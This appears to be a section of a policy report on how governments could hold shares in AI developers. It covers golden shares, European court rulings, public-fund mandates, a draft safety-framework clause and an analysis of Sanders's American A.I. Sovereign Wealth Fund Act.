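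But Norway also owned more than half of its main telephone company, Telenor, and Sweden owned over a third of its own, Telia. Britain had sold all its shares in BT by the 1990s, but full fibre reached only about a tenth of British homes in 2019. State ownership alone cannot explain these differences.

R Street's point about regulation has better evidence. In 2007 Germany passed a law that could exempt Deutsche Telekom's new high-speed network from rules requiring it to let competitors in. The European Court of Justice ruled against the law in 2009. A government that owned part of OpenAI might be similarly tempted to write lighter rules for it, even if its shares had no votes, because it would still profit.

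### British special shares

The British government holds a special share worth £1 in BAE Systems and another in Rolls-Royce, which makes the reactors for Britain's nuclear submarines. The BAE share protects rules in the company's constitution that bar any foreign investor from holding more than 15% and require the chief executive and most of the directors to be British. The Rolls-Royce share also limits foreign holdings and requires the government's consent before the company sells important parts of the business.

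These shares work mostly by deterring bidders. Few foreign companies bid for a business they know they cannot buy, so governments rarely have to refuse anyone, and the deterred bids are hard to count. The veto covers very little. It would not let a minister stop BAE from developing a dangerous weapon or make Rolls-Royce spend more on reactor safety. Britain handles reactor safety through regulators, whose powers do not depend on a share.

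A government may also decide not to use its veto. Britain had a special share in the carmaker Jaguar that stopped anyone from buying more than 15% of the company before the end of 1990. In October 1989, with Ford and General Motors both interested, the government said it would give up the protection early if Jaguar's shareholders agreed. Ford bought the company for £1.6 billion. Jaguar's managers had counted on the share to keep bidders away for another year, but they could not make the government use it.

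### When European courts allow a veto

European Union law protects the free movement of capital, meaning the right to invest across borders. From 2002 the European Court of Justice applied it to golden shares and similar government rights. It held that these rights can put investors off buying shares even when they treat foreigners and citizens alike. A government may keep such a right only if it meets several conditions:

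- It serves a legitimate public interest, such as public security or a reliable energy supply. A purely economic aim does not count.
- It does not discriminate by nationality.
- It is suited to that aim and restricts investors no more than necessary.
- The company and its investors can know in advance, from objective and precise criteria, when the government may use it.
- They can challenge the government's decision in court.

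Two rulings on 4 June 2002 show how the test works. France had a golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, and investors needed a minister's approval to hold more than 10%, 20% or a third of the company. The Court accepted that securing oil supplies was a legitimate aim, but it decided against France because no rule specified when the minister could refuse. Belgium had golden shares in two energy companies and could oppose the sale of pipelines and other strategic assets. The Court upheld these powers because the minister had to act within a short deadline, show a threat to energy policy and give formal reasons, and the company could appeal.

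In 2003, the European Court of Justice ruled against Britain over its special share in the airport operator BAA. The share let the government block the sale of certain airports and stopped any investor from holding more than 15% of the votes. The court rejected Britain's argument that the share was an ordinary matter of company law. Britain gave up the share, and a group led by the Spanish company Ferrovial bought BAA in 2006. Special shares in defence companies survived partly because EU treaties let governments protect essential security interests connected with arms.

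Germany's law on Volkswagen gave the state of Lower Saxony a different sort of veto. German companies normally need 75% of the votes for their most important decisions, but Volkswagen needed more than 80%, so Lower Saxony could block them with about 20%. The law also capped any shareholder's votes at 20% and reserved board seats for the federal and state governments. In 2007 the Court ruled against the reserved seats and against combining the voting cap with the higher threshold. Germany repealed the cap and the seats but kept the threshold. The Court accepted this in 2013, and Lower Saxony still has its blocking minority.

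These rulings would bind France if it wanted a golden share in Mistral, the French AI developer, but they do not bind the United States. A veto over "any release that the minister considers unsafe" would probably fail for the same reason as the one at Elf-Aquitaine. France could instead let the minister object within ten days if an outside test found that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and require written reasons and allow an appeal. That rule would look much more like Belgium's. The American golden share in U.S. Steel would have difficulty meeting the standard in these rulings, because the company's charter gives no criteria for refusing consent.

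### Does state ownership make companies perform worse?

On average, companies that governments control are less productive than private ones. In its April 2020 *Fiscal Monitor*, the International Monetary Fund compared about a million firms in 109 countries and put the gap at roughly a third. Part of the gap exists because governments often own companies that must serve unprofitable customers or keep people employed.

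Studies of privatisation avoid some of this problem by following the same company over time. Megginson, Nash and van Randenborgh (1994), in *The Financial and Operating Performance of Newly Privatized Firms*, examined 61 companies in 18 countries that governments had wholly or partly sold. Profit rose from an average of 5.5% of sales before the sale to 8% afterwards, and inflation-adjusted sales per employee rose by about 11%. But governments may have picked companies that were about to improve, and some companies gained new managers or faced new competition at the same time. R Street also cites 2024 guidelines from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but these are advice on how governments should run the companies they own and do not measure the companies' performance.

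Owning 5% of OpenAI would be very different from running a railway, and the research on minority stakes is more mixed. *Leviathan as a Minority Shareholder* (Inoue, Lazzarini and Musacchio, 2013) studied listed Brazilian companies in which the national development bank had bought small stakes. These companies earned a higher return on their assets, and those that were short of money invested more. The benefit shrank as Brazil's financial institutions improved, which suggests that the stakes helped mainly where private money was scarce. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised tens of billions of dollars privately, so they have less to gain from a government stake.

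*The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson, 2015) examined around 1,000 purchases of shares in listed companies by sovereign wealth funds. Share prices rose when the purchases became public, but by less than after similar purchases by private investors. The gap between the two price rises was larger when the fund took a board seat. The companies' sales growth and return on assets fell over the next three years. This study is probably the most relevant for a government choosing between a passive and a governing stake, and its results favour the passive one, at least for investors. It does not prove that the directors caused the decline, since funds may ask for seats at companies they already expect to have trouble.

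Start-ups may be different. *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015) found that companies backed by both private and government-supported venture funds raised more money than those with private backing alone. They were also more likely to be sold or listed on a stock market, mainly because of the extra money.

The evidence from Chinese AI policy is also mixed. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) concluded that state support had made the industry more competitive, but that private companies had produced most of the growth and the state had wasted some of its support, for example by allocating AI chips inefficiently. Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* adds that state money has helped inflate the valuations of young AI companies. Neither source separates the effect of owning shares from the effects of subsidies, cheap computing and other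 support.

None of these studies measures safety. If a government's director persuaded an AI company to delay a dangerous model for six months, the company's sales growth would fall. A study of company performance would count the slower growth as a drawback of state ownership, without measuring whether the delay had prevented an accident.

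## What would a published mandate for a public shareholder contain?

U.S. Steel's charter gives no criteria for using the golden share, so outsiders could not tell whether Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's reported threat to use it was meant to protect the supply of steel, jobs in Illinois or the president's popularity there. A government stake in an AI company could have the same problem if it came with votes or vetoes. If the government voted against a merger of two AI developers, it might be trying to improve safety, get a higher price or protect jobs, or it might be acting on a minister's dislike of one of the chief executives.

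A public mandate is a published document that states why and how a government will use its rights as a shareholder. The company, the other shareholders and the public can then compare the government's decisions with the mandate. It gives the government no extra power, since a 5% holder with a mandate still has 5% of the votes.

### Norway's fund

Norway's $2.3 trillion Government Pension Fund Global invests the state's oil and gas income abroad and pays for a quarter of the country's public spending. Nvidia, Apple and Amazon are among its largest holdings, according to MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*, so Norway is already a public shareholder in companies that build AI or supply its chips.

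Under the Norwegian government's *GPFG management mandate* (2023), the finance ministry deposits the fund's money with the central bank, Norges Bank, which must manage it by the ministry's rules. The bank then gives a more detailed mandate to the head of its investment arm, Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM). Both mandates are public. If they conflict, the ministry's prevails, according to NBIM's *Investment mandate Government Pension Fund Global*.

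Norway's finance ministry requires the country's sovereign wealth fund to seek the highest possible return at an acceptable level of risk, and to invest responsibly within that objective, according to the *Executive summary* of the government's 2026 white paper. The fund may not own more than 10% of the voting shares in a listed company, which keeps it from taking control of one.

Norges Bank votes the fund's shares independently of the finance ministry, as the Norwegian government's *The Government Pension Fund 2025* (2025) explains. A finance minister who dislikes the bank's votes can change the mandate in public, but is not supposed to tell the bank how to vote at a particular company.

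Since 2021 NBIM has announced its votes five days before each shareholder meeting, with an explanation if it opposes the board. In 2024 it supported a proposal that Apple report on its use of AI. The proposal won more than a third of the votes but failed. In November 2025 NBIM announced that it would vote against Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, which shareholders then approved by a wide margin. Announcing a vote in advance makes the fund predictable and may persuade a few other investors, but it doesn't make a small stake decisive.

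The fund has also published its expectations of companies on AI. In *Responsible artificial intelligence* (2023), its chief executive, Tangen, and its head of governance, Smith Ihenacho, wrote that boards are accountable for how their companies develop and use AI. They want independent checks on AI systems, regular audits, and additional controls on systems that pose particularly severe risks. The expectations do not define a severe risk or specify the additional controls, so a company that cut its outside testing from six weeks to one could still claim to meet them.

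Until November 2025, a separate Council on Ethics investigated companies for serious violations, such as contributing to human rights abuses. It could recommend that the fund sell its shares or put a company under observation. The central bank's board made the final decision and usually agreed. After a sale, the council published its full reasoning, which often rested on months or years of research. Waiting until then prevented other investors from selling first and pushing the price down.

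### Rules for other state owners

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024) asks governments to publish an ownership policy that ranks their reasons for owning companies. According to the OECD's commentary, unclear or contradictory reasons can make a state too passive or too eager to interfere. The government should also say which types of decision its ownership agency may give instructions on. The agency should vote its shares or explain why it did not, and keep records of its contacts with the company. The OECD wants the agency to be separate from the officials who regulate the market.

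These guidelines are not binding, and they apply only to companies that a state owns or controls. They would not cover a 5% stake in OpenAI. A golden share might count as control if its vetoes were broad enough.

Parts of the guidelines also fit AI safety badly. The OECD wants governments to stay out of operational decisions, and releasing a model is usually one. It also wants the state to have no more access to information than its shareholding provides. A contract that gave the government early notice of safety incidents might still comply if the government negotiated it as part of the stake, but other shareholders could fairly complain that they were told less.

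The Santiago Principles apply more directly to a small stake. They are 24 voluntary standards that a group of sovereign wealth funds agreed on in 2008, with help from the International Monetary Fund. Western governments feared at the time that foreign state funds would buy companies for political reasons. Under the principles, a fund should invest on economic and financial grounds and publish any other aims in its investment policy. It should disclose its general approach to voting, and it should not seek inside information from its government to gain an advantage over private investors.

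A fund that voted for AI safety could meet the disclosure standards by publishing that aim. But under the principles, a fund should also protect the financial value of its shares when it votes, so it would need to explain a refusal to approve a profitable release. Nobody penalises a fund for breaking the principles.

Britain published a mandate for much larger stakes after rescuing several banks in 2008. It put its shares in Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and Lloyds under a Treasury-owned company, UK Financial Investments. Under the framework, the company had to protect and create value for taxpayers and eventually sell the shares, with due regard for financial stability and competition. It also had to manage the stakes commercially and at arm's length from ministers, and stay out of the banks' day-to-day decisions, including those on individual loans and pay.

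The government also wanted the banks to lend more, and it pursued this through a separate contract. In February 2009 RBS promised £25 billion of additional lending over a year in a deal in which the state insured its bad loans. The bank's other shareholders could see what the government had asked for and what it had given in return. A government could do the same with an AI developer by putting safety conditions in a published contract and managing its shares purely for profit. It would then need a mandate mainly to stop officials from using the votes for anything other than profit.

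### Building a mandate for an AI stake

If the government wants to use its shares for safety, the mandate has to start by ranking the fund's purposes. Norway puts financial return first, which works for a fund that owns small stakes in thousands of companies. A safety mandate could put preventing severe harm first for a short list of decisions and return first for everything else. A promise to "balance" safety and profit would leave them unranked. The mandate should also name any purposes the fund may not pursue, such as protecting jobs in a particular state. Shareholders, unlike directors, may generally vote for their own reasons, so the fund's decision to put safety first would not put the company's directors in breach of their duties.

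The mandate would then list which decisions the fund will and will not act on, with a voting policy for each. The fund would have a say in some of the decisions below only if it had negotiated a consent right.

| Decision | Fund's default position |
|---|---|
| Weakening the safety framework | Refuse, with narrow exceptions |
| Restarting training after a safety pause | Agree once outsiders have checked the repairs |
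| Merger with another AI developer | Decide on safety first, then on price, and publish the reasons |
| Election of directors | Oppose directors who let managers ignore the safety framework; otherwise mirror the other shareholders |
| Executive pay, accounts and other routine votes | Mirror the other shareholders |
| Prices, suppliers, individual hires and the political content of model outputs | Take no action |

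The mandate must also specify **who may give instructions**. New Zealand's state pension fund has a good model. The finance minister may send the fund's managers a written direction about the government's expectations for risk and return, but must publish it and present it to parliament. The managers must take it into account, though the minister may not direct them to act against their duty to invest on a prudent, commercial basis. In 2009 the minister used this power to ask the fund to look for more investments in New Zealand, and everyone could read the request and see how far the fund followed it.

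An American version could let one named official instruct the fund's trustees in writing and require publication of each instruction within five days. The trustees would refuse any instruction that the mandate did not allow. They would also keep a public log of calls and meetings with the White House and government departments, because an official who wants a favour is unlikely to ask for it in a formal instruction.

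**Rules for directors** would cover how the fund chooses its nominees and what it may ask of them. The OECD recommends choosing people for their qualifications and removing them only for good cause, on a timetable separate from elections. The OECD would also bar politicians who can materially influence the company's operating conditions. For an AI developer, that should exclude anyone who decides on export controls or buys AI models for the government. The mandate could require the fund to nominate people who understand AI safety, but it cannot dictate how directors vote, because their fiduciary duty comes first.

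The mandate should require the fund to **disclose** every vote, consent and refusal, with reasons, and should list what the fund may keep secret and for how long. The Government Accountability Office, which examines federal agencies for Congress, could **audit** the fund by comparing each decision with the mandate. It would need staff with security clearances and technical training. Otherwise, it would have to trust the company's account of its own models.

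Finally, the mandate would specify **who can amend it**. If it is only a department's policy, the next secretary can replace it quickly. Federal agencies normally have to consult the public before they make a rule, but rules about public property are exempt, and shares may well count as public property. Congress could close this gap by writing the main purposes into law and requiring a 60-day wait for other changes. It could also bar the government from applying a change to a decision already before the fund. Otherwise an official who disliked what the mandate required could amend it the day before a vote.

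### A clause on weakening a safety framework

Suppose an AI developer's safety framework requires an outside laboratory to test each new model for hacking ability before release. The test takes six weeks, and the company wants to have its own staff do the testing instead. A public fund owns 5% of the shares and has a consent right over changes to the framework.

The company expects to lose $1 billion in profit if it has to wait for the test. The test would reduce the chance of a serious cyberattack by half a percentage point. An attack would cause $100 billion in damage, of which the company would have to pay $10 billion. Foreign hackers are breaking into American hospitals, and the Defense Department wants hospital security teams to have the model now so they can find and fix the flaws the hackers are using.

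A fund that cared only about its return would let the company drop the test, because its 5% share of the profit lost to the test is $50 million, while its share of the expected liability the test avoids is $2.5 million. A fund that looked only at the risk of misuse would refuse, because the test prevents $500 million in expected damage. A fund that weighed everyone's gains and losses might approve, since the $1 billion in profit exceeds the expected damage. A fund that put national security first might also approve, because of the hospitals.

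Suppose the mandate contains this vague clause: "The fund shall use its rights to promote responsible AI, a fair return and the security of the United States." An official could approve or refuse and comply either way. The official could decide for any reason, including a dispute with the chief executive, and cite one of the three purposes afterwards as the justification.

A rigid clause might read, "The fund shall refuse any change that removes or shortens a safety test." This is clear, but it leaves no room to help the hospitals. It would also stop the company from removing a test that no longer detects anything, even to replace it with a harder one. The company might avoid trying new safeguards because it could never remove one that turned out to be useless.

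A more workable clause could read:

> 1. The fund will refuse consent to, and vote against, any change that weakens the company's safety framework. A change weakens the framework if it removes a test, safeguard or outside review, postpones one until after release, or raises the level of capability at which one applies. Safeguards that the company has publicly labelled as trials are exempt for their first year.
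> 2. The fund may agree to such a change if an evaluator whom the company did not choose reports in writing that the new arrangement protects the public at least as well.
> 3. If the president certifies in writing that a specific threat to national security requires an exception for named users, the fund may agree to one. The exception lasts no more than 90 days, and only Congress may renew it.
> 4. The fund will not consider its own financial return in these decisions. It will publish each decision and its reasons within five days, but may withhold security details for up to a year.

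Under paragraph 1, dropping the laboratory's test weakens the framework because it removes an outside review. The fund then asks an evaluator to compare the laboratory's work with the company staff's. If the evaluator finds that the staff missed two of the ten dangerous abilities the laboratory detected, paragraph 2 does not apply and the fund must refuse the general change.

The president then certifies the threat to hospitals. Under paragraph 3, the fund may let the company give the model to named hospital security teams for 90 days, while everyone else waits for the laboratory to finish. The company still loses most of the $1 billion, and the fund accepts its share of the loss.

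This clause leaves some discretion. Evaluators can disagree about whether a new arrangement protects the public "at least as well", and an evaluator who hopes for more government work may give the answer officials want. A president could certify a threat that barely exists. The untested model might also do damage to the hospitals' networks that the 90-day limit would not undo.

The clause also does not stop a rival from releasing an equally capable model without any outside test. Customers may then move to the rival, leaving the public no safer. This would be less of a problem if the fund had the same consent right at every leading developer. Finally, the clause protects only the framework that the company already has, so it would achieve little at a developer whose framework is weak.

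### Trade secrets and security

One objection to a public mandate is that it would expose information that should stay secret. If the fund explained why it had refused to drop the test, rivals could learn that a new model existed and attackers could learn what it could do. Even announcing the refusal without giving reasons might move the share price.

The government can publish the mandate safely because it contains none of the company's information. Individual decisions are harder to explain publicly because the reasons may reveal such information. The fund could publish a short version of its reasons and give auditors the full version. It could also answer lawmakers' questions in closed hearings, which the OECD recommends for confidential matters. If the announcement could affect the share price, the company could tell all investors at the same time.

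These measures do not fully answer the objection, because even a short explanation may reveal a delay, and rivals can guess the cause. The fund could postpone the announcement until the company had released or abandoned the model, but then the public could not object in time. Secrecy can also spread to other decisions. Norway's finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, has said that publishing the reasons for selling shares posed dilemmas for the fund. Under temporary rules introduced in November 2025, the council sends risk assessments instead of recommending exclusions and does not publish them, according to the Norwegian government's *The Council's activities, 2015–2025*. A time limit on secrecy, such as the one-year limit in the draft clause, would at least let outsiders check old decisions.

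### Do published mandates constrain governments?

In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended part of the fund's mandate, the council's power to recommend exclusions, partly because the rules risked forcing the fund to sell some of its largest technology holdings, according to the pensions magazine IPE. That summer the fund had sold its shares in the American manufacturer Caterpillar on the council's advice, because the Israeli military used the company's bulldozers in Gaza and the West Bank, and the Trump administration had protested. Stoltenberg told the Financial Times that he wanted to avoid having to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet over their work for Israel, according to Dagens PS's *Förslaget*. The government denied that it acted to avoid upsetting the United States.

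LO's *Etisk forvaltning av oljefondet*, a report from Norway's trade union confederation, calls the change the most extensive since 2004. By mid-October 2026 the fund had made no ethical divestments under the temporary rules. A government-appointed committee then proposed permanently ending the council's right to recommend exclusions. The committee wanted to give the central bank more responsibility instead, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026). The council's chair, Svein Richard Brandtzæg, promised to resign if the government adopted the plan. He argued that the old system had taken politics out of the decisions, according to ABC Color's *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (2026). The government expects to publish its own proposals in spring 2027.

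The mandate did not prevent the suspension, but the government had to ask parliament for the change, defend it in public and appoint a committee to review it. No minister could quietly tell the fund to ignore the council. The suspension was also consistent with the mandate, which ranks return above ethics. This is a discouraging precedent for an AI stake, because the companies whose shares Norway did not want to sell include two of the largest investors in AI. A government that depends on income from AI shares would have a similar reason to suspend a safety clause.

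Britain's mandate did not stop politicians from intervening in the banks either. The framework left individual pay to the bank, but in January 2012 the chief executive of RBS, Stephen Hester, gave up a bonus worth nearly £1 million after the opposition threatened a vote in parliament. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the arm's-length arrangement disguised direct government control.

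The successor body, UKGI, took over the investment mandate in 2018. In 2023 Alison Rose, the chief executive of NatWest (formerly RBS), admitted that she had discussed the politician Nigel Farage's account with a journalist. The board said it still had confidence in her. Within hours the press reported that the prime minister's office and the Treasury had serious concerns, and she resigned overnight without the government needing to vote its stake of about 39%.

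The framework gave the banks little to enforce. HM Treasury's *UKGI Framework Document 2024* (2024), the current agreement between the Treasury and UKGI, "does not convey any legal powers or responsibilities", though both sides agree to follow it. An American mandate written the same way would rely on the goodwill of officials. It would be harder to ignore if a law let the company or its other shareholders ask a court to cancel a vote that breached it, though a court could do nothing about informal pressure, such as a phone call to the chairman.

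Funds seem to invest better when politicians are not involved in their decisions. Bernstein, Lerner and Schoar (2013) found in *The Investment Strategies of Sovereign Wealth Funds* that funds with politicians involved in their management invested more at home and tended to buy when prices were high. That result concerns who runs a fund, so it does not show that publishing a mandate keeps politicians out. Countries such as Norway that publish detailed mandates also have strong courts, a free press and professional civil servants, and nobody has separated the effect of the mandate from the effect of these institutions.

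### Who has proposed a mandate for AI stakes?

Nobody seems to have published a full mandate for a government stake in an AI developer. The closest proposal is a few paragraphs in Kalash's (2026) Tech Policy Press essay, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* He wants a separate public fund to hold the shares, not a ministry that regulates, buys or deploys AI. The fund's votes would be capped or suspended. Any board seats would go to independent people with "a narrow financial mandate", and the government would have no special power over what models produce.

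Kalash would therefore rule out the safety clause drafted above. He wants safety rules to come from general laws, enforced by independent regulators and courts. But he suggests that a state which provides money or computing power should negotiate for safety documentation to be held in escrow, meaning a third party keeps it and hands it over under agreed conditions. He does not specify those conditions, the size of the cap on votes, or who could change the rules.

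Universal Asset Owners told institutional investors to decide whether a public stake must be non-voting, at arm's length and compliant with the Santiago Principles. It also told them to check whether any draft covers voting, access to information and conflicts of interest, but it did not write such a draft itself. Sanders's bill at least states goals for its fund. The published reports of the 5% proposal are less specific about voting than the Obama administration's principles for General Motors were.

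## How would the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act use votes and board seats?

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) on 18 June 2026. The bill would give a public fund half the shares in every large AI company, including their voting rights, and seven commissioners would decide how to use those votes. Sanders told the Associated Press that the public needed "a significant seat at the table", and he described talk of a 5% stake as an attempt to buy the public off.

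The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. It had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, according to Fortune (2026), and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, Sanders would have to introduce it again. Even if it passed, Trump could veto it. Some people share Sanders's fear of concentrated power but want a different remedy (Schneier on Security, *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*).

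The bill's findings exaggerate the industry's support. They cite OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk as backers of a fund that would give Americans a say in decisions. But in the passages quoted, Musk proposes federal cheques and doesn't mention a fund, while OpenAI proposes a stake in economic growth without mentioning votes.

### Which companies would owe shares

The tax applies to any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. Four kinds of business count as AI:

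- data centres for AI
- chips, servers and other equipment for those data centres
- developing, distributing or selling a model whose training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros)
- advanced robotics.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia would owe shares under this definition, and perhaps a manufacturer that sells $200 million of self-driving tractors a year would too. A bank that only uses a chatbot would not. The definition does not exclude foreign companies, though Congress could hardly make the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC issue shares to the US Treasury.

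*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes the targets as the largest AI companies but does not list them. For a fund that owned half of each company to be worth $7 trillion, the companies would have to be worth $14 trillion in total. OpenAI and Anthropic were together worth less than $2 trillion when Sanders introduced the bill, so most of the fund's value would have to come from chipmakers, data centres and the AI businesses of larger technology companies.

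### Getting to 50% and staying there

A company would pay the tax in new shares. If it has 1,000 shares, it would have to issue another 1,000 to the Treasury for free. A private investor with 100 shares would keep them but own 5% of the company instead of 10%. The company would have to issue the new shares in the same proportions as its existing classes, so the fund would get half of each class. The bill would override any charter provision that limits the number of shares or requires approval to issue more.

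Sanders calls this a one-time tax, but Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) pointed out that the company would owe the fund more shares whenever it issued any to investors or staff. This would protect the fund's stake from dilution by making the existing private shareholders absorb all of it. Suppose the fund owns half of a company worth $100 billion, and the company raises $10 billion from new investors. The company is now worth $110 billion. The fund's half is worth $55 billion and the new investors own $10 billion, so the older private shareholders' stake falls from $50 billion to $45 billion, a loss of $5 for every $10 raised. OpenAI still depends on outside money, so it would have a strong reason to borrow instead of issuing shares.

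The penalty for underpaying the tax is also paid in shares. The formula adds the penalty to the original tax, so a company that paid nothing would owe 2,500 new shares for every 1,000 outstanding, which would give the fund 71% of the company. The penalty was apparently meant to raise the fund's stake only to 60%, which would also be a majority.

### Separating AI from other business

Companies that do other things besides AI would have 90 days to split off their AI business, and the fund would take half of only the AI business. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, would supervise the split. The deadline is not realistic. The telephone company AT&T took about two years to break up after agreeing to in 1982, and Alphabet would have to separate Gemini and its data centres from a search business that runs on both. The bill also contradicts itself on what happens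 if a company misses the deadline. One paragraph postpones the tax until the separation is complete, but the next imposes it at the deadline on the separated company, which may not exist yet.

Under the bill, no entity engaged in any other business may "hold" an AI company. If holding means owning any shares, Amazon and Google would have to sell their stakes in Anthropic, and a pension fund might have to sell too. A court could avoid this by reading "hold" as "control".

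An AI company also may not share a director with any entity that is not an AI company. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI's board, so they would probably have to leave one of the two boards. More independence might improve the Foundation's oversight. But if a court decided that the Foundation was engaged in another business, the Foundation could lose its shares in OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee might lose its power to stop a release. The ban on shared directors would also prevent the fund from nominating anyone who sits on the board of a university or a hospital.

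### Where the annual payments would come from

The fund could pay out 5% of its average market value each year, minus its running costs. If that value were $7 trillion, the payout before costs would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each American. Congress would have to appropriate the money every year and could spend it on cheques, health care, education or housing.

Sanders told Roll Call that the money would come from dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. Private shareholders would own the other half and get the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion.

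The fund could sell shares instead. The bill only prevents a payout from requiring a sale, although Roll Call reported that it forbids sales. Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, the law professors whose idea Sanders adopted, write in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* that the fund could regularly sell shares without diluting its influence. That might be true for a few years. If the fund sold a twentieth of its shares every year, its stake in a company that issued no new shares would fall from 50% to 39% after five years and 30% after ten. With 39%, the fund would still win most votes, but it could no longer be sure of blocking a merger.

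The fund may not give money to an insolvent AI company, or to any firm to keep it from failing. This ban applies only to the fund, so Congress could still rescue a failing developer with other money. It might be under more pressure to do so if every American expected an annual cheque from the industry.

### The seven commissioners

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, based in the Treasury, would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate the commissioners from lists that congressional leaders draw up, and the Senate would confirm them.

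| Seat | Who draws up the list |
|---|---|
| Chair | Senate majority leader |
| Vice-chair | Speaker of the House |
| Representative of labour | Senate majority leader |
| Person who has managed a large public or similar fund | Speaker of the House |
| Person who has developed, deployed or governed AI systems | Senate majority leader |
| Person with experience in privacy and data protection | Speaker of the House |
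| Representative of public safety or national security | Senate majority leader |

Sanders's office describes the names as bipartisan, but the minority leaders would not draw up any of the lists. The bill allows no more than four commissioners from one party. It does not set a minimum length for a list, so a leader could submit a single name. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* summary says one member will have expertise in AI safety, but under the bill's text, a former sales executive from an AI company could qualify for that seat after two years away from the industry.

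To prevent conflicts of interest, commissioners and their families may not own any part of an AI company, and commissioners must put their other investments in a blind trust. Commissioners also may not work for an AI company for five years after leaving office.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz compare the commission to the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms. Commissioners would serve five-year terms, which the bill does not stagger. If the Senate confirmed all seven in the same month, a president could replace them all at once five years later. The bill also does not specify how many commissioners must take part in a decision.

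### Five goals in no order

The commission must manage the fund to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. It must consult the labour secretary, whom the president can dismiss at will. Solvency is a weaker aim than return, so the commission would not have to maximize profit. It is unclear from the text whether solvency refers to the fund or the companies.

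The bill does not rank these goals. Suppose a company wants to release a model that can do most call-centre work and also finds security flaws in hospital networks, and it needs the revenue to repay its loans. Delaying the release would protect workers but make it harder for the company to stay solvent. Either choice could be better for public safety, since both hospitals and attackers could use the model to find the flaws. The commissioners could cite the bill to justify voting either way, which is the same problem as with a mandate to "balance" safety and profit.

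In practice, the commissioners might not put safety first. Sanders told reporters that they could stop decisions that would cause widespread job losses, according to Roll Call. A commission that used its influence to protect jobs might have to make concessions on safety tests, particularly at a company where the fund lacked a board majority.

### How many board seats would the fund get?

In a speech to the Senate on 1 June, *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, Sanders (2026) promised the government "equal representation" on each company's board, which would be five seats on a board of ten. But the Act's text directs the commission to seek "the largest number the Fund's equity interests entitle it to elect". Under the usual American voting method, a shareholder with half of the votes can win all ten seats if a few of the other shareholders do not vote.

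The wording is ambiguous because an ordinary share gives its holder a vote but no right to a particular number of board seats. The private shareholders could argue that exactly half the votes guarantees the fund no seats, since they could tie every election by voting together. At a listed company with millions of shareholders, they would rarely all vote the same way. If Sanders wants equal representation, adding a sentence that reserves half the seats for the fund would achieve it.

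The fund would have less power between board elections. At a Delaware company, shareholders normally need a majority of all the shares to remove a director, and the fund would be one share short. A merger needs the same majority, so the fund could block a merger but not approve one alone.

A board filled by the fund could dismiss the chief executive or require managers to get its approval before releasing any model. The bill would also require the fund's representatives on the board to advance the five goals. Unlike other directors, they could do so even when it conflicts with the financial interests of the company and its other shareholders, because the bill counts it as a proper purpose. Nobody could sue them for advancing the goals, or challenge a board decision made under this clause on that ground. A representative could therefore vote for a six-month safety delay that cost the company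 $5 billion.

The same protection would cover much worse decisions. A representative could justify almost anything by citing one of the five goals, and the bill does not let anyone sue a representative who ignores public safety.

The bill could even weaken a safeguard at OpenAI, whose directors may consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security. The bill overrides any charter provision that conflicts with its five goals, so a representative could argue for releasing a risky model because the company needed the money to stay solvent.

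### What would happen at Anthropic?

At Anthropic, the trust's Class T shares elect four of the seven directors. The founders' single Class F share has 50.1% of the vote for the other three, and the public's Class A shares have the remaining 49.9%. The bill would give the fund half of every class, so Anthropic would have to issue a second Class F share and double the number of Class T and Class A shares.

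The charter was not written for a second Class F share. If the two shares split the class's votes, each would carry 25.05% of the total vote. The fund would then have 25.05% from Class F and 24.95% from Class A, for a total of exactly 50%. The founders would fall from 50.1% to 25.05%. The fund would win all three seats unless nearly every other Class A holder voted with the founders.

The fund and the trust could deadlock over the other four seats, because each would have half the votes in Class T. Under Delaware law, the existing directors stay in office until shareholders elect successors, and a court can appoint a custodian if the deadlock continues. The trust's four directors would probably keep their majority for some time, but the trust could not replace any of them without the fund's consent.

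This might not be bad for safety, because either the fund's three directors or the trust's four could warn about a dangerous model. But the bill does not mention control classes, and its drafters may not have foreseen that the fund would have so much more influence at an ordinary company than at one with a trust.

### Could the fund slow several companies at once?

A single owner of half of every AI developer could make them all raise their prices. Economists call it common ownership when the same owner holds shares in several competing companies, and they worry that it weakens competition. The bill therefore forbids the commission from using its votes at two or more competitors in any way that coordinates, or "has the effect of" coordinating, their competitive conduct.

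That wording could also prevent the fund from slowing the whole industry. AI companies compete on how soon they release new models. Suppose the commission voted at OpenAI and Anthropic to require outside tests before each release, and both companies released their next models six weeks later than planned. Even if the commission cared only about safety, its votes would have affected how the two companies compete. If it acted at OpenAI alone, customers could move to Anthropic. Sanders said when he introduced the bill that the American people "must have the ability to slow it down", but this clause would make it hard to slow more than one company at a time.

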